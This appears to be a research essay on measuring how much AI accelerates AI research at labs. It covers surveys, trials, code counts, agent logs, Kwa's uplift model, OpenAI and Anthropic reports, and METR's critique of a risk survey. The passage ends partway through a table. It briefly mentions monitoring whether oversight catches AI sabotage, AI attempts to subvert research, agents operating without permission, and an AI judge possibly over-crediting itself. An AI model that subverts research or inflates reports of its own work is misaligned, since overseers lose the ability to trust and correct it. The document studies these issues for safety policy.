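Becker and colleagues checked 54 screen recordings of tasks where AI was forbidden and found that developers had used it in 3, at least one of them apparently by accident. If secret use were that rare (about 6%), the 40% saving in the example would appear as about 39%. In the actual trial, where AI slowed people down, secret use at that rate would have reduced the measured slowdown by only about one percentage point.

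The rate of cheating could easily be higher in a trial today. The developers in the early 2025 trial were recording their screens, and they expected AI to save only about a quarter of their time. Someone facing 20 hours of work that an agent could do in two has a much stronger reason to cheat. The developers in METR's second trial could avoid that situation by not submitting the task. Making participants complete every task they are given would prevent this, but would probably tempt more of them to use AI secretly.

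People in the AI group can also hide how much time they save. Workers who fear higher targets might finish in 6 hours and report 10, particularly if their employer is running the trial. If a quarter of the AI group did this, its reported average would be 7 hours. With secret AI use in the other group as well, the measured saving would fall to 2 hours out of 9, or 22%, little more than half the true 40%.

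Becker and colleagues relied on developers to report their own times, but compared these with the recordings. On the same set of tasks, the reported times gave a slowdown of 24% and the recordings gave 25%, which is good evidence against false reporting in that trial. However, a recording would not reveal that someone was deliberately working slowly, and it covers only the computer it runs on.

When AI does save time, both kinds of hiding make the measured saving too small. Withholding tasks from METR's second trial probably had the same effect. Other flaws can make the saving look too large. Some developers in that trial said the quality of their work depended on whether they could use AI, and a faster result is worth less if someone has to repair it later.

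### Hiding and enthusiasm in surveys

In a survey, people who hide how much time AI saves them pull the estimate down, while people who overrate AI push it up. Suppose AI doubles the output of every researcher at a lab. Seven in ten are enthusiastic and report a factor of 2.5. The other three fear higher targets and report 1.2. The average answer is 2.11, which is nearly right only because two large errors mostly cancel. If half the researchers hid their savings, the average would be 1.85. Using the median wouldn't help, because in the first case it would be 2.5.

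Relying on the trend would be just as risky. If people became more comfortable talking about AI and the share hiding their savings fell from three in ten to one in ten, the average would rise from 2.11 to 2.37, and the lab would seem to be speeding up even though its research had not changed.

The 40-point gap from METR's first trial can't be used to correct for this. The developers in that trial were answering an outside research group about projects they had chosen, so the gap probably reflects honest overestimation and very little hiding. An employee answering an employer may worry about targets or headcount, and social desirability bias can push answers in either direction. At a lab that celebrates AI, exaggeration is probably the larger problem, but a survey alone cannot confirm that.

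### Asking managers instead

Chan and colleagues list staff surveys among the most straightforward measures for a company to adopt, and say trials take significantly more effort. Trials may also get more expensive, because the more time AI saves, the longer people have to be paid to work without it. Labs will therefore probably keep relying on surveys. METR itself used employee surveys and about 15 interviews in its review of Anthropic between August and October 2026, alongside internal data on models, computing power and staffing, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

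METR recommends that labs define the question carefully and ask about value, which it expects to be more informative than the speed questions in earlier surveys such as Anthropic's staff polls. It also suggests surveying enough people, keeping the questionnaire short and returning to the same respondents over time, so that labs can compare respondents' forecasts with their later reports. These steps should reduce honest mistakes, but they don't give a worker who is hiding three days freed by automation a reason to disclose them.

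METR's other main suggestion is to ask managers, or staff who study productivity, how much AI has increased the value of employees' work. These people are closer to decisions about whether spending on AI tools pays off, and METR thinks their answers might be less biased. Managers also see what a whole team delivers, so they may give less credit for work that nobody needed, such as an unnecessary dashboard.

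But managers cannot report savings that their staff hide from them. If the researcher whose five-day experiment now takes two days keeps the other three days as free time, the manager will report no gain. If the researcher spends them on other useful work without saying so, the manager may attribute the extra output to talent or long hours, and so understate AI's effect even on value.

Asking both researchers and managers would help a little. If researchers anonymously reported that their speed had doubled and their managers reported a gain of 30%, the lab would know that something was wrong, but not whether the researchers were exaggerating or the managers were unaware of the full speedup.

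METR's survey also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, which might reveal hidden time savings more directly. The median answer was 29% of their salary. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the benefits of AI at work normally go to the employer. But workers who secretly keep the time they save get much of the benefit themselves, so they should be willing to give up a lot to keep the tools.

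METR proposes making the question more realistic by taking AI away from some respondents for a month. The researcher with three free days could avoid a visible drop in output that month by going back to working all five days. The price they put on keeping the tools could still reveal their free time, so they would have reason to answer honestly only if their employer could not see their answer.

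## Measuring research speedups from code, agent logs and compute records

A researcher who wants to hide that AI saved them three days can give a false answer in a survey or stay out of a trial, but it is harder to keep the work out of the lab's automatic records. The code repository stores every change, the AI system logs every request, and the computing cluster records when each experiment starts and stops. These records don't show how long the work would have taken without AI, so measuring a speedup from them always requires a further assumption.

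### Fourteen metrics and who can distort them

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, in four groups, for tracking the automation of AI research. The last column of the table describes how far hidden automation could distort the metrics in each group.

| Group | Metrics | Dependence on researchers' candour |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | AI performance on research tasks; AI compared with people and mixed teams; whether oversight catches sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; falls in the compute needed for a given result | Very little, since most of these test AI systems |
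| Survey | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Complete |
| Operational | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-made work; attempts by AI to subvert research | Little, though people can change what they do when they know they are being tracked |
| Organisational | Headcount and performance; how the company uses its compute; compute's share of research spending; what AI may do without approval | Indirect, since managers decide on staff and budgets using what they have been told |

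The survey on high-stakes decisions, such as which large training run to launch, is especially prone to misreporting. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers might understate AI's part in these decisions to protect their reputations.

The experimental metrics mostly avoid this problem, but a high score on a research test shows only what an AI system could do, and staff may be using it for much less. Compute efficiency is the exception because it measures the results of research. If a lab needs half as much compute as last year to reach the same benchmark score, its efficiency has doubled, regardless of who did the work or what they said about it.

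It is hard to tell why efficiency improved. Better data and larger training runs can raise it just as better ideas can, and some ideas improve efficiency more at larger scales. In one comparison that Chan and colleagues cite, switching from an older type of neural network to the transformer (the design behind today's chatbots) made training 6.3 times as efficient at one scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times the compute. A lab could therefore report a jump in efficiency mostly because it had bought more machines.

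### What a count of code leaves out

Merged code, meaning code accepted into a team's shared codebase, is the easiest output to count, but the share written by AI depends heavily on which code the company includes. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an early attempt to check a claim by Anthropic's chief executive, put the share at around 50% of merged lines, and probably closer to 90% of all useful code, including scripts run once and thrown away. By June 2026 the gap had narrowed. The Decoder reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code going into Anthropic's production codebase, and over 90% with scripts and experiments included.

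Counts of merged code miss throwaway scripts, which matter a lot in research because an experiment may need several of them and leave nothing worth merging. These counts also miss ideas that make a week of coding unnecessary.

Average code output per person depends on who is counted. Kwa notes that Anthropic's figures are averages over "active contributors", meaning anyone who has written code in the past twelve months. If a company has 100 engineers who each produce 10 units of code, and AI allows 50 salespeople to start producing one unit each, total output rises by 5% but the average per contributor falls from 10 units to 7.

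The date of a merge is also a poor guide to when the work was finished. The researcher who finished a five-day experiment in two days can wait until Friday to submit the code. The repository will then contain a normal week's output, and the researcher won't have said anything false.

### Usage logs and personal accounts

Logs can cover far more people than a survey. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, using a method designed to protect their privacy. But such logs usually don't record what happened to the output afterwards, such as whether a colleague used the code or deleted it.

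Heavier use also does not imply proportionally more output. According to *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)* (Neely, 2026), Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. Anthropic's published figures for code per person grew roughly eightfold between the first and third quarters. The comparison is rough, because the company was hiring and the code figures have slightly different definitions, but the two clearly did not grow in proportion. Some of the extra use may have gone into research that produces no merged code, and some may have achieved very little.

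Company logs also miss anything people do with a personal account or on their own phone. This was how many of Mollick's secret cyborgs got around workplace bans. If an analyst compares people who have logged AI use with people who apparently have none, hidden users end up in the wrong group. Say that AI doubles output, and that 30% of the apparent non-users are in fact using it privately. Their group's average output is then

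0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3,

and AI users appear to be only 2 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1.54 times as productive.

Comparisons over time can err in the opposite direction. When a company lifts an AI ban or buys a better tool, staff may move from their personal accounts to the official one. Logged AI use then surges, even though staff are working as before. An analyst who credited the whole year's growth in output to the new tool would be wrong about when the gain occurred.

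Staff using AI through personal accounts is probably a smaller problem at AI labs than elsewhere, because lab staff can often use models that the public can't, and they could be fired for sending unpublished research through a personal account. But a lab's logs may still be scattered across several tools, and it can be hard to tell which person or project was responsible for agents that were started by other agents.

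### Experiments, working hours and staff

The logs of a lab's compute cluster may be the best evidence of hidden time savings. For example, a job might be logged as finished on Tuesday evening, while the researcher presents the result on Friday as a full week's work. This gap doesn't prove that the researcher saved time, since they may have spent those days checking the result or waiting for a colleague. A manager would need to know how long such checks normally take, and that also changes as AI gets better at them.

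Counting experiments is less informative. When an agent can set up a run in minutes, researchers will test ideas they would once have rejected after some thought. Ten quick runs may teach them less than one well-designed run. Weighting each experiment by its compute does not solve this, because an experiment that uses a lot of compute isn't necessarily useful.

Time tracking would cover more of a researcher's week than code, agent logs and compute records do. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to sort a researcher's on-screen activity into categories such as writing code, designing experiments, attending meetings, instructing agents and reviewing their work. A shift from writing code to instructing agents would be strong evidence of automation. The software would not capture thinking done on a walk, or how tiring it is to review an agent's work. It might reveal three idle days,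 but a researcher who knows about it could hide them by leaving a paper open on the screen. Many researchers would also object to being watched so closely, which is a problem for a company that competes for their talent.

Headcount may be a late sign of automation, although payroll departments already have the figures. The number of researchers should eventually fall if AI replaces them, but before that AI may make each researcher more valuable. Chan and colleagues accept that headcount could stay high or even rise while people are still needed for tasks such as setting research direction. Hidden automation can also keep headcount up, because a company has no reason to shrink a team if it doesn't know about the savings.

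The last of these records is the split of spending between compute and staff. Chan and colleagues define the capital share of AI research as

capital share = compute costs for research ÷ total research spending.

A lab that spends $60 million on compute and $40 million on staff has a capital share of 60%. If it doubles its compute for one enormous training run, the share rises to 75% with no increase in automation. If competition for researchers raises pay by half, the share falls to 50%, even if agents are taking over more of the work. Pay at AI labs is high enough for this to matter. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, puts the cost per person at more than $100,000 a month.

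A breakdown of how the lab uses its compute would help separate these cases. If compute for internal agents grows faster than compute for serving customers, the lab is probably automating more of its own work and not just growing. Neely reports that the list-price value of Anthropic's internal Claude use first exceeded its monthly personnel expense, excluding stock compensation, in April 2026. That comparison overstates the shift in cash terms, since Anthropic doesn't pay list price for its own model.

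### Detecting AI-written code

When there is no record of whether a human or an AI wrote a piece of code, an analyst can try to infer it from the code's style. A detector learns from examples of human and AI code, then estimates which group a new piece resembles. This method needs no cooperation from the programmer, which makes it attractive for studying hidden AI use, but the detector's mistakes can badly distort the result.

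Let *t* be the share of AI-written code that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human-written code that it flags by mistake. If AI wrote a share *p* of all the code, the detector will flag

flagged share = *t* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*),

which gives

*p* = (flagged share − *f*) ÷ (*t* − *f*).

Suppose a detector flags 85% of AI-written code and 5% of human-written code. If it flags 60% of a company's code, the true AI share is about 69%. But these error rates come from testing the detector on particular models and programmers. If staff have since moved to a new model whose code the detector catches only 65% of the time, the same 60% reading implies an AI share of about 92%. If a company switched models halfway through a study, its measured AI share could therefore fall even though the true share had risen.

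Using the same detector to accuse individuals would be dangerous. In an office where AI writes 10% of the code, humans would have written about a third of the pieces it flagged. In an AI lab where AI writes 90%, almost all the flagged code would be AI-written, but so would 59% of the code the detector classified as human.

Real code also rarely has a single author. A programmer may rewrite half of what an agent produced, or ask an agent to tidy up code written by hand. Chan and colleagues think companies may need systems that track which portions came from AI, and point to a labelling standard proposed by Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name. Labelling code as it is written avoids having to guess its origin later. Labels would still miss code that somebody copied from a chatbot on their phone, and detection would be most useful for such code.

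Even a perfect detector of AI-written code would measure only AI's share of the code. At labs where that share is already above 90%, it can't rise much further, but the time saved could still grow several times over.

### From code output to researcher uplift

Kwa's model starts from the growth in total code output instead of AI's share of it. In the simplest version, where coding used to take half of a researcher's time, Anthropic's eightfold increase implies an uplift of √8, or about 2.83.

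That simple version assumes that the *elasticity of substitution* between coding and other research work, written σ, is 1. This elasticity measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. It is zero for left and right shoes, since extra left shoes are useless by themselves, and high for butter and margarine. Nobody knows the right value for AI research. More code may hardly help if researchers are short of good ideas, but it can replace a lot of careful thought if they can try everything and see what works.

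To allow for other values, Kwa introduces *g*, the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding. Uplift is then

*U* = [β × *g*^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1)),

where β is again the share of time that coding took before AI. Anthropic did not report *g*. It reported *M*, the growth in code output, which also depends on whether researchers now spend more or less of their time coding. If they divide their time in the way that is best for research, the two are related by

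*M* = *g*^σ ÷ *U*^(σ − 1).

For example, if σ is 2 and β is one half, then *U* = (*g* + 1)/2 and *M* = *g*² ÷ *U*. If *M* is 8, *g* is about 4.8 and the uplift, *U*, is about 2.91.

The result is close to 2.83 because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a good substitute for other work, researchers move most of their time into coding, so a fairly modest speedup per hour can explain eight times the output. If it is a poor substitute, they spend less time coding and need a much larger speedup per hour to produce the same amount. At a σ of 0.5, the speedup would have to be about 23-fold, but uplift is only about 2.75 because much of the extra code adds little.

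The cancellation depends on the number 8. Kwa shows that, near σ = 1, raising σ by one unit changes the logarithm of uplift by about

β(1 − β) × [(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*].

The expression in square brackets is zero when *M* is *e*², or about 7.39. When *M* is 8, it is only 0.08, so the choice of σ makes almost no difference.

The choice of β affects the estimate much more. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of what people suggested when asked, and admits substantial uncertainty about it. In the simple version, an *M* of 8 gives an uplift of 1.87 if coding used to take 30% of research time and 4.29 if it took 70%.

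If compute is fixed, an uplift of 2.83 gives a research speedup of about 1.77, using Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55. The lab's research may be accelerating much more than that. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which alone would speed up research by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

### Wordy code and code that nobody needed

All these figures assume that a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as a line written before AI. For uplift to fall below 2 in the simple version, eight times as many lines would have to be worth less than four times the old output, which is equivalent to more than half of the new lines adding nothing.

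AI might write more lines of code for the same task. In METR's early 2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where AI was allowed as on tasks where it wasn't. Kwa uses a central estimate of 1.83 but calls it sketchy. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by 1.83 gives about 4.4, which lowers the uplift estimate to about 2.1.

AI may also speed up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. In a second version of the model, Kwa assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If researchers split their coding time evenly between the two before AI, it would make them about 23 times as fast on low-stakes code and 2.8 times as fast on high-stakes code, for an uplift of 2.49. Over a plausible range of splits, the uplift is between 2.33 and 2.66, or between 1.84 and 2.08 with the correction for wordiness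 as well.

Some of the new code may also come from Cadillac tasks, which nobody would have bothered to do by hand. The model partly accounts for this by treating each extra piece of code as worth less than the last. But it also assumes that researchers spend their time in whatever way helps research most. Kwa doubts this because AI often makes coding more fun, so people may do more of it.

Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, puts more weight on these problems. In a comment on a draft, he suggested that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase would be closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold. Uplift would then be about 1.6 and the research speedup about 1.3.

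Kwa reasonably argues that wordier code should explain little of the later growth in Anthropic's code output per person, which was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the following quarter. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and newer models did not seem much wordier. The argument is weaker for code that nobody needed, which becomes more tempting to produce as coding takes less effort. The estimate also omits some effects that would raise it. For instance, if AI makes the other half of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, uplift rises from 2.83 to 3.22.

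### Forty-five times the code

Anthropic's filing to go public in October 2026 contained a much larger number. According to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), the average amount of code contributed per engineer per day from July to September was more than 45 times the 2024 average. The baseline is 2024 alone instead of 2021–2024, but this should matter little to the model because Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's production code before 2025.

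The table shows the results of Kwa's equations for both figures, with β = 0.5. The three rows for 45 are new calculations that neither Kwa nor Anthropic reported.

| Growth in code | Elasticity (σ) | Speedup per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift | Research speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8× | 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 | 1.74 |
| 8× | 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| 8× | 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 1.80 |
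| 45× | 0.5 | 550 | 4% | 3.68 | 2.05 |
| 45× | 1 | 45 | 50% | 6.71 | 2.85 |
| 45× | 2 | 23.5 | 96% | 12.23 | 3.96 |

As a check on the last row, a *g* of 23.46 gives an uplift of (23.46 + 1)/2 = 12.23, and 23.46² ÷ 12.23 is 45.

The three uplifts differ by about 6% at eight times the code, but at 45 times, the highest is more than three times the lowest. The expression in square brackets has risen from 0.08 to 3.4, so the estimate is about 40 times as sensitive to σ. The uplifts diverge because, at a σ of 0.5, the work AI doesn't help with limits how much a researcher can achieve. Even infinitely fast coding could not raise uplift above 4, and 3.68 is close to that. At a σ of 2, uplift has no such limit and keeps growing with the amount of code.

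Time tracking could narrow this range considerably, because the three rows imply very different shares of time spent coding. If Anthropic's researchers still spent 30% of their time on coding, the same equations would give a σ of about 0.8 and an uplift of about 5.6. If they spent 10%, uplift would be about 4.3. The company would first have to decide what counts as coding when its engineers mostly direct and review the work of agents. The share could be large if reviewing counts, but might be close to zero if only typing does.

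The figure of 45 probably overstates the growth in useful code. The increase from 8 to 45 within about a quarter is far steeper than any earlier in the series, so the company may have changed what it counts. According to *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026), the filing doesn't define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. It also doesn't give the share of the AI's code that reaches users without human corrections. As agents write more code, people have time to read less of it, which removes one of the main checks on its length.

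Anthropic's own judgment of its progress offers a partial cross-check. In November 2026 the company announced that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on the models it expected to have, and that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The threshold is for overall AI progress, which rises less than research speedup, so a research speedup slightly above 2 would be compatible with that assessment, but one of 3.96 would be hard to reconcile with it.

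The comparison also shows roughly how inflated the code count may be. If the true research speedup in that quarter was no more than 2, uplift was at most about 3.5. In the simple version of the model, an uplift of 3.5 corresponds to about 12 times the old amount of useful code, so nearly four new lines would be needed to match one old line. That would mean a lot of wordy or unnecessary code, but the amount is not absurd for a company where agents can produce code so easily.

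### When people are rewarded for the count

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful once people treat it as a target. For example, the number of lines of code programmers write can track useful work fairly well while nobody is looking at the total. Once a bonus depends on it, programmers have a reason to write three lines where one would do.

Padding code took programmers effort before AI, but an agent can now add unnecessary tests, rewrite a working file or split one change into six unattended. If everyone at a lab tripled their code in this way without achieving anything more, the simple version of Kwa's model would give an uplift of √3, or about 1.73, even though there was none. The token leaderboards at Meta and Amazon similarly inflated usage figures.

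Code counts can also be too low. If managers use this quarter's code to set next quarter's targets, programmers have a reason to hold some of it back, which is known as the ratchet effect. If a lab rewards high output and then raises its targets, staff could pad their work and hide the time they save in the same month, and no one could tell from the total which was more common.

Companies also have a reason to skew their numbers when outsiders act on them. Chan and colleagues note that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. It could do so without falsifying anything, by leaving out experimental code or by counting occasional contributors to lower the average per person. A fixed definition of what to count makes this harder, but companies can also use it to work out exactly what to adjust.

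A lab that wants accurate numbers for research can avoid some of this by keeping them out of performance reviews and reporting them only for large groups. It can also check how much useful work the count represents. Chan and colleagues propose examining random samples of AI-made work for defects, and reviewers could use the same samples to judge whether each change was needed and how long it would have taken by hand. This brings back human judgment and its errors, but reviewers, unlike the workers, would not risk losing free time by reporting how much time AI saved.

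## What AI labs report about their own acceleration

OpenAI and Anthropic have published far more about their own acceleration than Google DeepMind has. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures come from agent logs, counts of code, staff polls and ratings by AI models. The two companies measure different things, so readers cannot tell which is accelerating faster.

### OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to figures OpenAI released at the same time, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August (Fortune, 2026). Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked.

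eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 agent-workdays is 24.8 hours of running time for each eight-hour human day, summed across agents working in parallel. A researcher who runs four agents for a little over six hours reaches that total. An agent might do a person's full day of work in one of those hours, or might spend it waiting for a job to finish, so the figure doesn't mean that the staff achieve three or four times as much.

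Use is also uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI processing a day, but the 90th percentile was above $7,000, so a minority of heavy users could account for most of the running time. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The rates exclude sessions with an unclear outcome. If 50 of 100 sessions clearly succeeded, 20 clearly failed and 30 were unclear, the published rate would be 71%, while the true rate could be from 50% to 80%.

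OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks, which has six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. High-level planning made up a small share of the output, but this is weaker evidence of human control than it seems, because OpenAI measured the share in tokens and decisions need few of them. An agent might write 50,000 tokens of code for an experiment and then recommend in one sentence that the team abandon the project. Epoch AI also suggested using the list to survey researchers about how much AI helps with each task, but OpenAI has not published such a survey.

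OpenAI's most persuasive figure may be the decline in requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for support. Nobody had an obvious reason to distort this number, and it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of time saved. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. However, more reliable infrastructure could also have reduced the need for help, and OpenAI says only that, to its knowledge, the questions did not move to another channel run by people.

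OpenAI does not combine these figures into an estimate of how much its research has sped up. It expects overall progress to speed up less than the individual measures, because tasks that agents cannot do will take up more of researchers' time and compute may become scarcer. The number of experiments per researcher is also an imperfect guide to overall progress, since it rose while the company's compute was growing.

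### Anthropic's staff polls

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them, publishing the results that December (Anthropic, 2025). On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work and that it made them 50% more productive. They put the figures for a year earlier at 28% and 20%. About one in seven said their productivity had more than doubled.

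Respondents also estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. If the percentages are shares of output, this new work made up about 16% of everything they produced (0.59 × 0.27). Someone who produced 1.5 times as much as before would have produced only about 1.26 times as much of their old kind of work. The rest would be work, such as interactive dashboards, that had not previously seemed worth the effort.

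Anthropic noted that the 50% roughly matched a 67% rise in merged pull requests (sets of changes that a team accepts into its code) per engineer per day after its engineers adopted Claude Code. But if coding used to take half of their time and the average pull request was still worth as much, the 67% rise would imply an uplift of about 1.3 under the simplest version of Kwa's model, which is close to the 1.26 for old work and lower than the 1.5 that staff reported.

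*When AI builds itself* reported much larger numbers in June 2026, with engineers merging eight times as much code. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. It also gave the baseline as 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another, a difference that matters because output per engineer had already started to climb in 2025.

The same report included a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as they would have without AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude many Cadillac tasks. Anthropic still expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. If the respondents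 overestimated by the same factor as the developers in METR's first trial, the true figure would be about 2.7 times.

The first poll covered engineers and researchers across the company, while the second covered only research teams and asked about one model, so the results of 1.5 and 4 do not establish a trend.

Anthropic's other evidence mostly concerns what Claude can do. On the most open-ended coding tasks, the share of sessions in which Claude succeeded without correction, as judged by a Claude model, rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. In another test, Claude models read the start of 129 real research sessions in which the researcher was about to take a wrong turn, and proposed the next step. A Claude judge that could see how each session ended preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months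 earlier. Because the test covered only moments when the researcher did badly, it does not show that Claude has better judgment overall.

Some of the most striking examples are hard to convert into time saved. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of errors. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic lists it among work that nobody would otherwise have done, so the company did not save four years of labour. METR (2026) warns in a July note on measuring AI agents that reports of AI's contributions to research favour successes, which makes them hard to generalise from.

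### An index that Claude rates

In September 2026, Anthropic released an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its* (2026) says the company will publish such measures regularly. According to the index, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the measured work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

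IT之家's Chinese-language article *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude evaluator rated the result on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. "Led" appears to correspond to level 4, where AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt and a person only supervises.

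Claude might give itself too much credit in these ratings, though Anthropic's June report includes some evidence against this. When Anthropic repeated the next-step test on 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, the Claude judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so it wasn't simply favouring AI. But rating a whole category of work from documents is a different job, and two copies of Claude may misread the same documents in the same way. Anthropic could have people rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's scores, then measure how often their ratings agree with Claude's.

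The index also depends on what staff write down. A researcher who presents an agent's analysis on Slack as their own could lower the rating for that kind of task, and one who boasts that Claude "did everything" could raise it. The evaluator could use agent logs to correct some of these errors, but only if they could match each log to the right piece of work.

Even an accurate rating would be a poor measure of speed. Suppose a task used to take ten hours, and a researcher now spends four hours directing Claude through it. If a slightly better model reduces this to three and a half hours, the task may move from level 3 to level 4. The index would then count it as newly led by Claude, although the researcher saved only another half hour.

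By a rough calculation, if the 26% of work that Claude led took no human time and everything else took as long as before, researchers would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). If Claude also halved the time for everything else, they would be 2.7 times as fast. The published index is compatible with both speedups.

### What Google DeepMind reports

Google DeepMind appears to have published nothing comparable, such as a staff poll on productivity, a total for agent use or an automation index. Google took part, along with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but that exercise assessed the risk that AI agents inside the companies might operate without permission, not how much the agents speed up research.

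Because Google has been silent, public discussion of acceleration relies heavily on two other companies, and a surge at Google could go unnoticed for longer. The silence isn't evidence that Google's research has sped up less.

### Why the pace matters for safety policy

*When AI Builds AI*, a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a July 2025 workshop on the automation of AI research. Some experts saw this automation as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Others thought it could dramatically accelerate progress and produce systems that pose extreme risks. The experts disagreed about how likely that outcome was, but CSET concluded that the automation of AI research could be a source of "major strategic surprise" and that preparation should start now.

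Faster progress leaves less time to find and fix problems. If a safety test takes six months and the pace of research doubles, models will advance during the test by as much as they used to in a year. A government that bases its plans on last year's pace would also act too late.

OpenAI's September report gives an example of how hard it can be to slow research by restricting one model. On August 7, the company limited where staff could run its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2% the following week. But the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall, so some of the research seems to have moved to those models.

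### A risk conclusion based on 16 people

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to argue that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The company reasoned that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, and that AI research would be an early indicator for other dangerous fields. It relied on the survey because Opus 4.6 had done too well on most of the company's autonomy tests for them to be informative.

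In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found serious problems with this survey. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most reassuring answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would all have chosen that answer, and the survey would have looked unanimous.

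Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question again, but Anthropic decided that this person had clearly been answering something different, and wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

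METR objected that this counted a missing response as a negative one. A more accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one did not answer directly.

Contacting only the people whose answers implied more risk could also bias the result. Someone who chose "unlikely" because they were thinking of a harder threshold would not have received a message. METR thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed these five hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

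The wording might have influenced people too. Staff read in the survey's opening line that it was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" the next safety level. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR also doubted that staff could judge the limits of a model they had not used for long, given how badly developers had judged AI's effect on their own work.

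METR's most important objection was to the reasoning, because AI that cannot fully automate research may still accelerate it enough to be dangerous. For example, AI could write all the code, run every experiment and analyse the results while people chose the overall direction. Research might be going several times as fast even if sixteen employees correctly said that no model could replace an entry-level colleague.

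METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original Risk Report. The company had been right about this model, but the same survey could have produced equally reassuring results for a more dangerous one. Outside evidence also won't always be available in time, because a lab may use a model internally for months before the public can try it.

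METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option for very low probabilities, such as below 1%. It also suggested that Anthropic track earlier signs of acceleration, such as how efficiently it trains models and how much it spends on research. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but let METR publish it without redactions. In an updated version, METR dropped the objection about the missing answer because it expected Anthropic to correct the Risk Report.

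### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August 2026, Anthropic was more directly addressing the possibility that METR had raised. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress, and in that month's Risk Report it acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

This can be true even though its engineers merged eight times as much code. The table follows the figures from code to overall progress.

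| Quantity | Multiple | Basis |
|---|---|---|
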